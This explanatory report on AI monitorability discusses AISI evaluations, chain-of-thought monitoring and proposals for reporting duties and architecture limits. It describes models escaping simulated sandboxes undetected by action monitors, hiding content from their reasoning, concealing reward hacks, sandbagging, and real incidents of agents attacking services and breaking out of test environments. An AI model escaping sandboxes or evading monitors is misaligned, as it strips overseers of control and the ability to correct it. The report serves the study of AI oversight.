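AISI had expected some of this. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined five sources of evidence about what an AI system is doing: its behavior, its chain of thought, its internal activations and circuits, its memory, and training that encourages honesty. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and other organizations. Their main conclusion was that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes.

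The follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), came out on December 2. It used AISI's pre-release tests of models to track the properties that monitoring depends on. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives several of the figures. Astra's horizon without written reasoning was now about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for any model tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

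Results for monitors that see only actions are less reassuring than OpenAI's. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while such a monitor watched. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so a customer's model would probably do less harm. A newer model, identified only by a code name, reached 32 percent. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which again suggests that simple misbehavior is the hardest to catch.

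According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. A developer who builds a safety case on them therefore has to allow for unmeasured errors.

### Is one imperfect layer enough?

Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring mostly accept these limits. Korbak and colleagues point out that every other known method of oversight also lets some misbehavior through. On this view, a monitor should be judged by whether the developer is better off with it than without it, and the evidence is clearly that the developer is. Jordan Taylor, who worked on both AISI reports, gave a similar personal assessment alongside the first. He thought people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did something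 bad, either through the chain of thought or because the systems admitted it, but that this might be "easy-mode" compared with what comes later.

Critics object to how much OpenAI relies on chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI writes about losing confidence in its monitors if the decline continues, but critics think the results for Astra already justify losing some. They also doubt that the other layers are ready to take over. If the company depends on chains of thought to investigate incidents, detect sandbagging and find out whether a model recognizes its tests, a decline in monitorability weakens all three at once.

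Recent incidents have made the dispute more urgent. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI must remain scrutable as it becomes more capable, because accountability depends on being able to find out what a system did. They cite the attack on Hugging Face, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems, a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department, and hacks of several companies by Google's Gemini after it broke out of a test environment. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions an incident during the institute's own testing. The chain of thought is often the best record investigators have of why agents did such things, even if no monitor stopped the run.

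Both sides can be right about different claims. The tests of Astra support the claim that a monitor with access to reasoning and actions will catch most blatant sabotage by current models. But a control case depends on the claim that a model with bad intentions could do no serious harm, which the tests do not support.

### Reporting duties and limits on architecture

Developers have agreed on some norms, but these are voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, recommends in its January *Issue Brief* (2026) that developers publish monitorability evaluations, avoid training chains of thought to look nice, prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning, and consider monitorability when choosing algorithms and data. OpenAI has followed the first recommendation. Guan and colleagues released most of its evaluation datasets in April, and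 the Astra system card contains the results that critics now use against the company.

The norms are loosely worded. The Forum qualifies its advice on training and architecture with "all else equal" and says that other considerations may override it. In a competitive market, there often are such considerations. The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish their models' raw reasoning, because public attention might lead companies to clean it up. In Google DeepMind's small experiment, rewards tied to the text made a model mention fewer of its reward hacks, which suggests that this worry is justified. Without the raw reasoning, however, outsiders have to rely on the developer's own tests or on summaries. During AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks.

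Another proposal, from Redwood Research (2026), is that AI companies regularly report, with external verification, how far their architectures allow models to reason or communicate outside the text. Companies would also share evidence about how monitorability changes with architecture and training, so that others could judge whether a gain in performance was worth the loss of monitorability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in all the properties that oversight relies on, design systems to preserve them, and invest in newer techniques as a fallback. Such reporting would have settled part of the argument about Astra's design within a day, but it would not by itself have stopped OpenAI from releasing the model.

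Regulators already have some basis for asking. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. The framework covers its released models and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, where the risk is that they get around oversight. OpenAI has to assess and manage that risk, but it still decides how monitorable a model has to be.

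A fixed limit would go further. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants voluntary commitments to become mandatory safety standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. This is a notable admission from someone in his position at a leading developer, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything specific.

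A limit on architecture, such as a maximum opaque serial depth, would be the easiest to check because an auditor can calculate that depth before training. It would exclude designs like Coconut, which could be far worse for monitoring. But if OpenAI is right that architecture did not cause Astra's decline, such a limit would not have prevented it. Nor would it stop better pretraining from increasing what models can do without a chain of thought.

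A limit on measured ability, such as the longest horizon a model may have without written reasoning, would address that growth directly but be much harder to enforce. The developer would learn the model's horizon only after paying to train it, and the measurement could be too high because of contamination or too low because of sandbagging. A regulator would also have to choose the limit in minutes, and no evidence yet links a horizon in mathematics to a particular level of danger.
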